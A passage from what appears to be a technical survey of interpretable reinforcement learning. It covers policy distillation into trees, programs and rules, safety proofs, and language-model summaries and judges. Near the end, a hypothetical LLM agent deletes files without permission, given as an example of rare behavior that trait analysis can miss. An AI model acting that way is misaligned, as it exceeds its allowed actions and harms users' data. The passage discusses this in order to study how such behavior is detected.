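| Reaching a goal around a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

These are averages over 20 runs. Q-values mainly reduced the number of regions, and they improved the return clearly only for the walker.

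One run on Mountain Car needed just three regions. In the region around the starting point, the force on the car is

$$-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

where $x$ is its position and $v$ its velocity. At low speed, the formula pushes the car left, up the nearer slope. Once the car is rolling back to the right, the velocity term dominates and the same formula speeds it up. Near the top of the right-hand hill, another region simply applies full force to the right. This explains the strategy better than a list of thresholds would.

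The explanation gets much harder to read as the number of features grows. The walker has 24, and Deproost and colleagues concede that boundaries based on the nearest center may be too complex to give any insight. The method also relies on the network's Q-values, so it may not add detail where those values are wrong for a dangerous situation.

### What a proof about the tree proves

VIPER's original purpose was to produce policies that a computer can check. Each leaf of a tree assigns a single action to a simple block of states, so a solver that also has the environment's equations can check every case. In simplified Pong, the tree played 50 test games perfectly, but the solver found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues corrected this by adding one question at the top of the tree, and the solver then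 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

Only the tree failed in the case that the solver found, and the proof also applies only to the tree. It would apply to the network only if the network always chose the same action as the tree, or if we could limit the effect of their differences.

Such a limit is easy to derive. Start the tree and the network in the same situation, with the same random events. Their episodes are identical until they first choose different actions. If they disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of visited states and an episode lasts $H$ steps, the chance that the episodes ever differ is at most $H\varepsilon$. So if something bad happens with probability $\hat p$ under the tree, its probability $p$ under the network satisfies

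$$p \le \hat p + H\varepsilon$$

For the driving agent over 100 steps, $H\varepsilon$ is 75%. Even with a proof that the tree never crashes, the agent could still have up to a 75% chance of crashing.

Farooq and Iqbal state the same limit and acknowledge that it is useless for their drones, where $H\varepsilon$ is $200 \times 0.021$, or 420%. They required a collision risk of at most 1% and calculated 0.3% for the trees. For the limit to show that the networks also meet this requirement, the trees could disagree with them in at most about one state in 29,000. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming that would take about 86,000 independent states without a disagreement.

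They therefore also ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Event | Calculated from the trees | Measured with the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. They failed the requirements for capturing all the targets (at least 50%) and for dividing up roles. The safety figures transferred well to the networks because only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks happened close to another drone. But the evidence about the networks comes from simulation, which could have been run without the trees. The calculation for the trees isn't a strict proof either, since it models the other drones with statistics from recorded runs.

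Dispoto and colleagues derive a limit on lost return that also depends on the difference between the two policies. It multiplies the square of the largest difference in any state by $\gamma/\bigl(2(1-\gamma)^3\bigr)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that multiplier is 495,000, although the return can't exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. If the policies choose different actions in even one state, the limit is therefore too large to be informative. Dispoto and colleagues use the formula to guide training, where it is more helpful.

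### Explaining the network or deploying the tree

One response is to run the tree instead of the network. The tree is then an exact account of the policy in use, so any proof about the tree also holds for that policy. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses a definition that counts a model as interpretable only if the model itself is transparent, so explaining an opaque network afterwards would not be enough.

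If the tree itself will be deployed, it is less clear why it should imitate a network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) objects that distilled trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the expert well. In the corridor example, a surrogate that can only go left or only go right should go right, even though going left would imitate the expert better. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *SPOT* (2025) therefore recommends optimizing the tree for return without a teacher. Some methods do this by temporarily softening the tree's yes-or-no questions so that it can learn by small adjustments, as a neural network does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* changes the task so that every optimal solution corresponds to a tree, then solves the new task with ordinary reinforcement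 learning.

There are good reasons to distill a tree from a trained network instead of training one from scratch. A tree trained from scratch can't explain a network that is already in use. Dispoto and colleagues look for the simple policy most like the expert's, not the best simple policy, because they want to understand the expert. Ringer and Tokic argue that pruning a distilled tree shows what is lost with each simplification, while training a small tree directly shows only the result.

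Using a decision tree as the policy doesn't guarantee safety, however the tree was trained. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined three VIPER trees and three directly trained trees for the pole-balancing task, all with nearly perfect returns. The researchers represented the possible starting states as boxes, split the boxes wherever the tree changes its action, and calculated which states each piece could reach next. They could not prove any of the six trees safe for 200 steps. The boxes are slightly too large, so this kind of check can raise false alarms, but the researchers found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so 1,000 test episodes would almost certainly have missed the problem. The original VIPER paper proved its pole-balancing tree safe for only ten steps, a test that all six trees also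 pass.

Developers who deploy the tree can repair it. König and colleagues traced each possible failure back to earlier states and started half of the new training episodes there. They repeated this several times, checking the tree each time. In pole balancing, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. The same amount of extra training from ordinary starting states raised the number of steps proved safe to at least 85.2. On Mountain Car, which required reaching the goal within 200 steps, none of the 12 original trees passed. After retraining, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without the traced failures.

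For harder tasks, replacing the network may reduce performance too much, as it did for the simulated robots. The remaining option is to check the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers solvers that take a trained network and a safety requirement, then return a counterexample, a guarantee or a list of unsafe regions. Checking gets harder as networks grow. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues measured how much the input could change in each of five Pong states before the action changed. The calculation took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and was still unfinished after an hour for the fifth.

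## Distilling a policy into rules or a program

Programs can express conditions that ordinary decision trees handle badly, such as those that combine two features. If an agent brakes whenever it would hit the car ahead within three seconds, a program can divide the gap by the closing speed and compare the result with 3. Programs can also use memory, as in "stay in lane if you changed lane in the last five steps". With loops and relations between objects, one line such as "stay if any car in the next lane is close behind you and faster" can cover any number of cars.

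There are far more possible programs than small trees, too many to search them all. Researchers therefore decide in advance which features and operations a program may use, and this choice limits what the finished account can express.

### A language, a sketch and a search

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled networks that drive a simulated racing car. Their programming language contains numbers, basic operators such as + and >, an operation that picks out a single reading from a sensor's history, and another that combines several readings, for example by adding them up.

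The user also supplies a *sketch*, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. For the racing car, the program had to be either a single PID controller or several, with conditions on the sensors to choose between them. A PID controller is a standard device that moves a quantity towards a target using the current error (proportional), the sum of recent errors (integral) and the latest change (derivative). The search fills in any conditions, along with the targets and coefficients:

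1. Train a neural network to drive, and record its observations and actions over a lap.
2. Generate a pool of programs that fit the sketch and imitate the network, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, ask the network what it would have done at each point, and add the answers to the records. This is the same idea as in DAgger.
4. List programs with a similar structure, giving priority to short ones, and tune their numbers. Keep the program $e$ with the smallest total distance from the network $e_N$ over the recorded histories $H$:

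$$\sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

On the easier of two tracks, the network averaged 54 seconds per lap and the program 62. On the harder one, Aalborg, the network took 110 seconds and the program 159. Without the sketch, or without step 3, the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race on either track. Without the network as a guide, it found one only for the easier track, with a lap time of 127 seconds.

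### One program, line by line

This is the accelerator program for Aalborg, in slightly simplified notation:

```
if   -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

The first line checks whether the car is in the middle of the track. TrackPos runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, so on a track 10 meters wide, the car has to be within 5 millimeters of the center line.

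If it is, the second line sets a target engine speed of 0.44. The first term presses the accelerator when the engine is too slow. The next term adds up the last five errors, but its coefficient is so small that it hardly matters. The last term eases off the accelerator when engine speed is rising, and it's so strong that a rise of 0.01 since the previous step outweighs an error twelve times as large.

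The third line is the same except that the target is 0.40. At a steady engine speed of 0.42, the program therefore outputs about +0.08 on the center line and −0.08 elsewhere. It holds the engine at a nearly constant speed, slightly higher when the car is exactly centered, and uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

The program is much less convincing as a description of the network. The network chose each action from a single observation, so it can't have compared the engine speed with the previous reading, as the program's strongest term does. Verma and colleagues judged the programs by lap time and reward, but their other tests show large differences in behavior. On Aalborg, the network's steering varied almost four times as much as the program's. The program finished races on all four tracks that neither had trained on, while the network crashed on every one. These are good reasons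 to prefer the program as a driver, but someone who read it to learn about the network would wrongly expect the network to steer smoothly and drive safely on new tracks.

### Improving the program and the network in turn

Imitation also passes on the network's failures. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which doesn't rely on one fixed teacher. It starts with a simple hand-written program $\pi$ and repeats two steps. The *update* step leaves the program alone and trains a network $f$ to correct it, so that the combined policy

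$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

earns more reward. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the correction small. The *projection* step then searches for a program that imitates $h$, and this program replaces $\pi$ in the next round.

Under simplifying assumptions, including a convex cost, Verma and colleagues prove that the average program over $T$ rounds costs more than the best possible one by at most about

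$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

up to a constant factor. Here $\epsilon$ is the error in projection, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are the noise and bias in the network's training signal. The errors from each round therefore don't pile up.

The table gives median lap times over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Track | Network | Program imitating the network | PROPEL program |
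|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 s, 24% | 108 s, 24% | 94 s, 4% |
| E-Road | 90 s, 28% | 127 s, 28% | 119 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 101 s, 40% | 163 s, 40% | 147 s, 12% |
| Ruudskogen | no median, 68% | no median, 68% | 125 s, 16% |
| Alpine-2 | no median, 92% | no median, 92% | 257 s, 16% |

The imitating programs crashed exactly as often as their networks. The PROPEL programs crashed much less and did better on unfamiliar tracks, finishing in 10 of 20 combinations of training and test track, compared with 2 of 20 for the networks. But when PROPEL started from a trained network instead of the hand-written program, it failed on several tracks.

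PROPEL builds a readable policy but can't explain an existing one. Its teacher changes every round, and the final program may behave very differently from any network already in use.

### Measuring readability without readers

Programs are easier to read than networks only if they are reasonably short and simple. Because testing this on people is expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two substitutes. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ a lot, because a large tree takes up many bytes but uses only one path per decision.

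To make the comparison fair, they "unfolded" every policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got almost the same score, because ordinary software does the work inside optimized library calls.

In one study, researchers distilled about 40,000 policies from existing networks: 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. Each distilled policy was a weighted sum of the features, an ordinary decision tree, a tree whose tests combine several features, or a small neural network. Trees ran faster than neural networks, which matches earlier studies of human readers, but a neural network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

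No type of policy was best on every task. A small neural network best balanced reward and readability for the lunar lander, and a tree did for Pong. Simpler policies didn't always earn less reward, and in Pong the most complex ones failed to solve the game. The number of features in a state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. In Seaquest, a game with 180 features, none of the distilled policies reached the target score.

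These scores measure how much effort it takes to read a program, but not its accuracy or whether its terms mean anything to people. Deleting the fog test from a program for the driving agent makes the program shorter and faster, so both scores improve. Kohler and colleagues also point out that a loop whose length depends on the state would unfold into a program of a different size at each step, so their method needs more work before it can handle such loops.

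### Learning logical rules from examples

Inductive logic programming searches for rules that explain a set of examples, using terms that people choose beforehand. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) apply it to an agent's recorded decisions. They translate each state into facts, such as "a requested shelf is one cell to the north". The rules should imply the action the agent took but not the other actions. A solver then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits.

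In one task, two robots deliver requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. One of the learned rules is

```
forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).
```

which means "move forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north". The same rule covers any shelf, whereas a tree would need a separate feature for each position.

Even readable rules can be misread. Veronese and colleagues paraphrase another rule as an instruction to load a shelf when the robot is one cell below it, but the printed rule requires a requested shelf at distance 0 to both the east and the south, which seems to describe a robot already under the shelf.

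They measure how well the rules fit with an *activation rate*. For an action $a$, it is

$$\frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules gave } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}$$

For the warehouse rules as a whole, the rate rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so the rules still missed most of what the robots did. The rate was much higher for loading than for moving. In larger warehouses it fell for every action, but it fell least for loading.

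The activation rate has a serious flaw, because it doesn't penalize rules that also apply when the agent does something else. For the driving agent, the rule "always change lane" would have a perfect activation rate for lane changes, although the agent stays in its lane 74.25% of the time. The sensible rule, "change lane if there is a slow car and the left lane is free", would get only 97%.

Veronese and colleagues also compare rules between agents using a *semantic distance*, which is low when two sets of rules give the same actions in the same situations. In a game where two agents defend a target against a third, the defenders' rules differed almost as much from each other as from the attacker's. This is probably because each defender covered a different landmark, a division of labor that the total reward doesn't show.

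### From Shapley values to a policy

The most direct route from single-decision explanations to a policy is to build the policy out of the explanations. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, proposed a method for this, later called SILVER:

1. Compute the Shapley values of all features in each recorded state, which gives one list of numbers (a vector) per state.
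2. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find points on the boundary between clusters, and look up the states they came from.
4. Fit a linear formula to those states, and choose the action by its sign.

On a pole-balancing task, the formulas for three different networks all earned the maximum reward of 500 over ten test episodes. But the argument for the method has gaps, which we can check with the driving agent.

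Li and colleagues start from the fact that the Shapley values in a state add up to the policy's action minus its average action. The driving agent's action is 1 when it changes lane and 0 when it stays, and its average is 0.2575. The values therefore add up to 0.7425 in every state where it changes lane and −0.2575 in every state where it stays. This means the Shapley values for the two actions always lie on two parallel planes, and a boundary can run between them.

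In the proof, that boundary is at the average action plus half the gap between the actions, which is 0.7575 here, so both planes are on the same side of it. This mistake is easy to fix, since the correct midpoint is 0.2425. Any plane between the two would also separate them, so the proof's claim that the boundary is unique is wrong.

A larger problem is that we can't learn the policy's rule from this separation. We need to know the policy's action to compute the Shapley values, and summing them only gives that action back. An agent that followed an arbitrary table of actions would produce two equally neat planes. Also, no states lie between the planes, so the lookup in step 3 can only return a state from one side or the other.

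The step back to a formula can then fail. For example, the "exactly one" policy changes lane if there is a slow car or a free left lane, but not both. Its Shapley vectors form two perfect clusters, one for each action, but the best linear formula in the original features gets only three of the four states right.

Pole balancing works because a linear rule is enough for that task. The results for Mountain Car are harder to explain. One of the three published formulas sensibly pushes the car in roughly the direction it is already moving. But within the standard game's position and speed limits, the other two always push right, which can't get the car up the hill. Li and colleagues still report that these two did better than the original networks, so the formulas must use rescaled inputs or contain an error. Readers can notice this discrepancy because the formulas are short.

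Later versions of the method rely less and less on the Shapley values. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) still uses them to pick boundary states but labels those states with the actions the policy takes there, because closeness to a cluster is ambiguous when there are many actions. Qian and colleagues call the original method "potentially misaligned" and train their models on every recorded state, with the policy's own actions as labels. This is ordinary distillation, since the Shapley values only accompany the result.

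Linear formulas also fail when there are more actions if they treat an action's number as a quantity, because the numbers are only labels and averaging them is meaningless. In the Atari game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, Qian and colleagues rounded the output of a linear regression to the nearest action number, and the return dropped to essentially zero.

### Programs written by language models

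A language model can write a program directly, without searching through a fixed grammar. But in most recent work, the program is meant to perform a task rather than explain an existing policy. In *Program Distillation* (2026), for example, the teacher is the language model itself, which writes a control program and revises it using feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) has the model write both the features and the policy that uses them. For a game where an agent must unlock a door, the model first defined features such as "there is a key in the cell ahead". It then wrote a policy that follows a list of priorities: open the door if it is directly ahead, pick up a visible key, take the key to the door, and otherwise explore. The researchers ran each program, and if it failed, they described the failure to the model and asked for a new version.

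*Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) comes closer to distillation. A language model writes the structure of a program, and the method fits the program's numbers to demonstrations. The model also writes code to analyze where the program's behavior differs from the demonstrations, then uses the findings to revise the structure. If the demonstrations were recordings of a trained policy, the same procedure would produce an account of that policy.

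A language model has read a lot about how people drive, so it could easily write a sensible rule about slow cars and free lanes before looking at any records. We would then have to check that the program fits the agent and doesn't just describe a good driver.

### When the vocabulary has no word for fog

A program can only use conditions that its vocabulary can express. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), for example, translates the raw state into concepts that people understand before it learns a scheduling program. This makes the program readable, but the program can't use any information that the translation leaves out.

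Suppose the vocabulary for the driving agent contains only "slow car ahead" and "left lane free". The search returns a clean rule: change lane if both hold, otherwise stay. It matches the agent in 99.25% of visited states, and no larger program or longer search can do better. If $z$ is the description of a state in the chosen vocabulary, the highest possible fidelity for a program that uses only $z$ is

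$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_a P\bigl(\pi(s) = a \mid z\bigr)\Bigr]$$

because the program has to treat all states with the same description alike, and the best it can do is choose the agent's most common action in them. The rule gives no sign of an exception. The remaining 0.75% looks like noise.

The warehouse study may contain a real case. The robots turn left or right and move forward, so the effect of each move depends on which way a robot is facing, but the vocabulary has no term for that direction. If "north" means compass north, a rule such as "move forward if there is a shelf to the north" makes sense only for a robot facing north. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the rules fit movement poorly because robots can combine moves in different ways to get the same result. The missing direction is another possible reason, and it would also explain why the rules for loading, which doesn't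 depend on direction, fit so much better.

The same study includes a car at an intersection. The car's network received the speed of every vehicle, but the rules could refer only to positions. The rules fitted speeding up and slowing down well but were worse at predicting when the car would keep its speed. Veronese and colleagues note that keeping a low speed is quite different from keeping a high one, a difference the rules couldn't express in terms of positions alone.

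Removing terms that seem unimportant can create the same problem. Veronese and colleagues scrambled one term at a time and measured how much the activation rate fell. They suggest that the term for other robots could probably be removed, since scrambling it lowered the rate least. By that test, fog would be the first term removed from a vocabulary for the driving agent.

The disagreements between program and policy can reveal a missing term, as long as we look at them with more information than the program had:

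1. Run the policy and save the raw input, the description in the chosen vocabulary, and the actions of both policy and program.
2. Group the states by description. If the policy always takes the same action within a group but the program takes a different one, the vocabulary is sufficient and the search failed. If the policy's action varies within a group, something may be missing. For a policy that acts partly at random, query it several times on the same input first, to see whether chance explains the variation.
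3. Cluster the disagreements by the raw input, and compare them with states that have the same description but no disagreement.
4. Change the suspected cause on its own and check whether the action changes. If it does, add a term for it and search again.

In 10,000 visited states, the driving agent departs from the rule about 75 times. Clustering these departures by the two known features gives three groups of about 25. In each group's feature combination, the rule is "stay" and the agent departs from it 1% of the time, which looks like random error. But the camera images show fog in all 75 states, and in none of the 7,425 states with the same feature combinations where the agent follows the rule. If the errors were random, only about one of the 75 would be in fog. With a term for fog, the search can find the full rule: change lane if there is fog, or if there is a slow car and the left lane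 is free.

The method needs raw inputs that show the fog and a sample that includes foggy states from several drives. If all 75 disagreements came from one drive, they would share the road, the time of day and the traffic as well as the fog, and the clusters alone couldn't show which of these mattered.

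## Having a language model write the summary

Trees, rules and programs give an action for every state, but they can be too long to read. A language model can instead summarize a record of the agent's behavior in a few sentences, such as "The agent usually stays in its lane and changes lane to pass slow cars." This summary is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify what the agent will do in a given state, so it is harder to check than a rule.

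### How SySLLM works

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, introduced a method of this kind, and Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended it to longer episodes. The current version works as follows:

1. Run the agent and turn each observation and action into text. In small grid worlds, a fixed set of rules writes captions such as "facing a locked door with a key to the left" and "move forward".
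2. Store the captions in order, with the reward so far and the episode number. The researchers recorded 50 episodes per agent in the grid worlds and 5 in Crafter, a larger survival game.
3. Give the records to a language model, along with a description of the environment and the task, and ask for a concise summary of the policy. If the records are too long, split them up, summarize each part, and then summarize the summaries.
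4. Generate several drafts and convert each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Rank the drafts by their distance from the average embedding, and keep the one in the middle of the ranking.

Drafts close to the average tend to make general statements, and drafts further away tend to include more specific details. The first version of the method generated ten drafts and kept the fifth closest to the average.

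This procedure compares the drafts only with each other, not with the agent. If all ten contain the same false claim, the final summary will too. If only one draft about the driving agent mentions fog, that draft will probably be among the furthest from the average, and the method will discard it.

### Agreement with experts

Admoni and colleagues compared the language model's summaries of eight agents with summaries by graduate students who had experience in reinforcement learning. Three students per agent watched a two-minute video and followed the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then split the summaries into single claims and gave one point for a match and half a point for a partial match.

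On average, the language model's summaries covered 84.0% of the experts' points, and the experts rated the precision of the model's own points at 83.9%. The paper doesn't give a separate rate of invented claims, but a rejected claim loses a full point and a partial match loses half, so the experts rejected at most about 16% of the claims outright. For example, all three experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

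These figures measure agreement with people who saw two minutes of video and could easily have missed rare behavior themselves. These people also differed from each other. For one agent, the model's summary covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's.

Admoni and colleagues also compare claims with performance figures, which is a weaker test. They match an agent's 93% success rate with the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. To test whether the agent prefers the *nearest* key, we would have to offer it two keys at different distances. They also match a 100% success rate with "jumps gap consistently", but agents in that environment can't jump, and the agent actually walks through a gap in a strip of lava. This may just be loose wording, but the success rate would be the same whether the description was right or wrong.

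### Preferred, but no more accurate

In a study, 192 participants watched two minutes of ordinary play, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. They rated the written summary higher on all eight measures, and 75.5% preferred it overall.

Participants then saw either texts or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos for three agents and matched each summary to one of three short recordings. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any agent. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the video ($p = 0.0008$).

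Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. One had noticed that the agent sometimes turned at seemingly random corners, and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the language model received only captions, rewards and a description of the task, and had no access to the agent's network, so any reason in the summary was a guess, as a viewer's would have been.

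### Errors in a summary of the driving agent

Suppose the captions for the driving agent mention the slow car and the left lane but not fog. The lane changes in fog then look like random exceptions, as they would with a program whose vocabulary has no term for fog. The language model might leave them out or write that the agent "occasionally makes unnecessary lane changes", which is true but doesn't help anyone predict them. We can find this fault before writing the summary by changing one feature of the raw input at a time and checking whether the caption changes.

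If the captions do include fog, the model may add a plausible motive: "In fog, the agent moves left to keep away from cars it can't see clearly." The agent moves left in fog, but nothing in the records supports the motive. It makes the agent sound careful, although half of these moves are into an occupied lane. The task description in the prompt probably encourages such mistakes, because it describes what a sensible agent would try to do. One remedy is to derive a prediction from each motive and check it against the records. An agent that wanted to keep away from other cars would move left less often when the left lane was occupied, but this agent always moves left in fog.

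Rare episodes can also disappear when the model summarizes summaries. Suppose fog lasts for whole episodes and affects 1% of them. The model summarizes the episodes in batches of 50 and mentions a pattern only if it appears in at least 5% of a batch, which means at least three episodes. The chance that a batch contains at least three foggy episodes is 1.4%.

More data barely helps. With 5,000 episodes, about 50 are foggy, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of the 100 batch summaries mentions fog. But if the final summary also leaves out anything that appears in fewer than 5% of the batch summaries, the chance that it mentions fog is about 1%. To avoid this, we can have the model list exceptions separately in each batch and copy the lists unchanged into the final summary.

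As a partial safeguard, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prompts a language model to compare the best and worst runs in each batch and to support major observations with quotes from named runs. If the driving agent crashes in fog, the comparison could bring up those episodes. But the quotes come from summaries of the runs, so they can't include details the summaries left out.

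### Turning text back into rules

A text is easier to test if it names a condition for each action. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes a system that answers questions such as "When will you do this action?" The system uses a language model only to translate the question into a database query. An algorithm then divides each feature into levels such as "low" and "high", clusters the states in which the agent took the action, and finds the levels that the states in each cluster share. A fixed template turns the result into a sentence. The researchers tried three language models instead of the template, but the models omitted some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

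They then convert the text into rules. If a condition appears under several actions, the preferred version of the rules uses the action the agent took most often under that condition. The researchers can check how many recorded states the text doesn't cover, how many conditions appear under more than one action, how often the rules match the agent, and how much reward the rules earn when they control the system.

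In a simulation of mobile-phone antennas, the rules with the highest fidelity matched the agent in 80.2% of recorded states and earned a reward of 10.1, compared with 11.1 for the agent. A simpler set with two levels per feature matched the agent in 70.4% of states but earned 10.9. Both fidelity figures come from the records the researchers used to write the explanations, so fidelity could be lower in new episodes.

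Terra and colleagues also found that discarding rare states improved fidelity. In each cluster, they kept only the most common combinations of levels, enough to cover a chosen share of the states. Across their tasks, the rules matched the agent in 67.4% of states when this share was 70%, and in 63.1% when they kept all states. They conclude that the rare states are most likely outliers.

That conclusion would be wrong for the driving agent. In 96% of its lane changes, the weather is clear, there is a slow car ahead and the left lane is free. If all the lane changes fall into one cluster, only this combination is kept. None of the remaining states has fog, so the text would read: "I change lane when there is a slow car ahead, the left lane is free and there is no fog." This is worse than leaving fog out, because people would expect the agent not to change lane in fog.

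### Language models as judges

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so researchers also use language models as judges. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as both writers and judges of explanations. Seven models received the state, the action, the attributions and a task description, and explained single decisions in pole balancing and a lunar landing game. Experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for soundness, meaning consistency with the game's physics and the agent's goal. They also scored fidelity, which here means mentioning the features with the largest attributions.

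In the landing game, average soundness with ordinary prompting ranged from 0.48 for the smallest model to a perfect 2.00 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 1.05 with ordinary prompting and 1.84 when it criticized and revised its own explanations. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so current models probably make few errors on tasks this simple.

The judging results are more worrying. Three of the models voted on 198 explanations. They recognized 66% of the unsound ones and rated over 18% of them fully sound. They gave the right score to only one of the 12 explanations that experts considered partly sound. When the researchers added more explanations with deliberate errors, the judges caught 76 of 95 unsound ones and rated nine fully sound. They tended to reward fluent explanations that got a few points right, even if the rest was vague or missing, so they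 might also approve a summary of the driving agent that omits fog.

The scoring rules could also penalize a true account of bad behavior, because an explanation gets zero for soundness if it contradicts the agent's goal. For example, the judge might reject the correct explanation "In fog, the agent moves left even if there is a car there" if its instructions give the goal as safe driving.

### Summaries for teams of agents

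For a team, a summary also has to describe who does what and in which order. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) study teams whose members act on their own observations without a shared clock. They list the tasks each agent completed in an episode and combine the lists into one diagram, joining them wherever agents shared a task. An arrow means one task came before another. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

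Fixed templates then turn sets of these diagrams into answers about the team's behavior. For example, for agents 2 and 4 to complete task C, task A "must be completed" and task B "may need to be completed". The templates use "may" when the order of the tasks is unclear from the records.

In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for separate policy graphs of each agent. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on the diagrams and 3.1 with the graphs.

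Each diagram provably preserves the order of tasks in its own episode, but the order may differ in other episodes. In the search-and-rescue simulation, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so each diagram represents 1% of the episodes. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the explanations of when agents do a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. People could hardly use such explanations, but a language model rewriting them to read more smoothly might choose an order of tasks and state it as fact.

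### Analyzing many transcripts

At each step, an agent built on a language model often writes some reasoning and then calls a tool or replies to the user. This reasoning can serve as a ready-made explanation of the step, and researchers can look for patterns across more transcripts than anyone could read.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) automates a social science method for deriving categories from data. Researchers label concrete incidents, group the labels into categories, and revise the categories as they sample more data, until new data adds nothing. On more than 7,500 transcripts, the automated version produced reproducible categories that covered most of the failure types people had identified earlier. The paper also uses the categories to predict which runs would fail.

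The $3/n$ rule also applies to this stopping point. After 100 transcripts without a new category, up to about 3% of transcripts could still contain behavior that no category describes.

*Taxi* (2026) can assign steps to clusters by text similarity or fixed text patterns, without calling a language model. This avoids the risk that a model will misread a step, but someone still has to work out what each cluster means.

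Other researchers start from a fixed list of behaviors. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) introduces such a list, Act·ONOMY, and applies it to 3,455 descriptions of agent behavior from 211 papers. The software checks that its quotes appear word for word in the source to guard against invented evidence.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used the same list to look for lasting differences between models. They collected 345,667 transcripts and analyzed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. A language model labeled 947,383 steps and supported each label with a short quote from the step. From these labels and the agents' choice of words, the researchers calculated 318 features, such as how often one kind of action follows another. They adjusted the features for the task and for the software around the model, then kept those that passed three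 tests:

- **Stability.** They randomly split the transcripts for each model and task in half and calculated the correlation $r$ between the averages of the two halves. A feature passed if $2r/(1+r)$ was at least 0.7, which requires $r$ to be at least 0.54.
- **Consistency.** Models that scored high on the feature in one task had to tend to score high in others, with an average correlation between tasks of at least 0.3.
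- **Differences between models.** These had to account for at least 10% of the variation in the feature.

Only 79 features passed. Zhao and colleagues reduced them to six traits, including "planful" and "talkative". Newer models were more planful, and more planful models tended to succeed more often.

The tests make it less likely that a few odd runs will be mistaken for a general habit, but they also filter out important exceptions. If a model deleted files without permission in only one kind of task, that feature could fail the consistency test. The sample also contained at most 30 transcripts for each combination of model, task and surrounding software. A behavior that occurs in 1% of transcripts would have a 74% chance of being missing from all 30. A feature can also pass when 90% of its variation is between runs of the same model, so it may be a poor guide to any single run.

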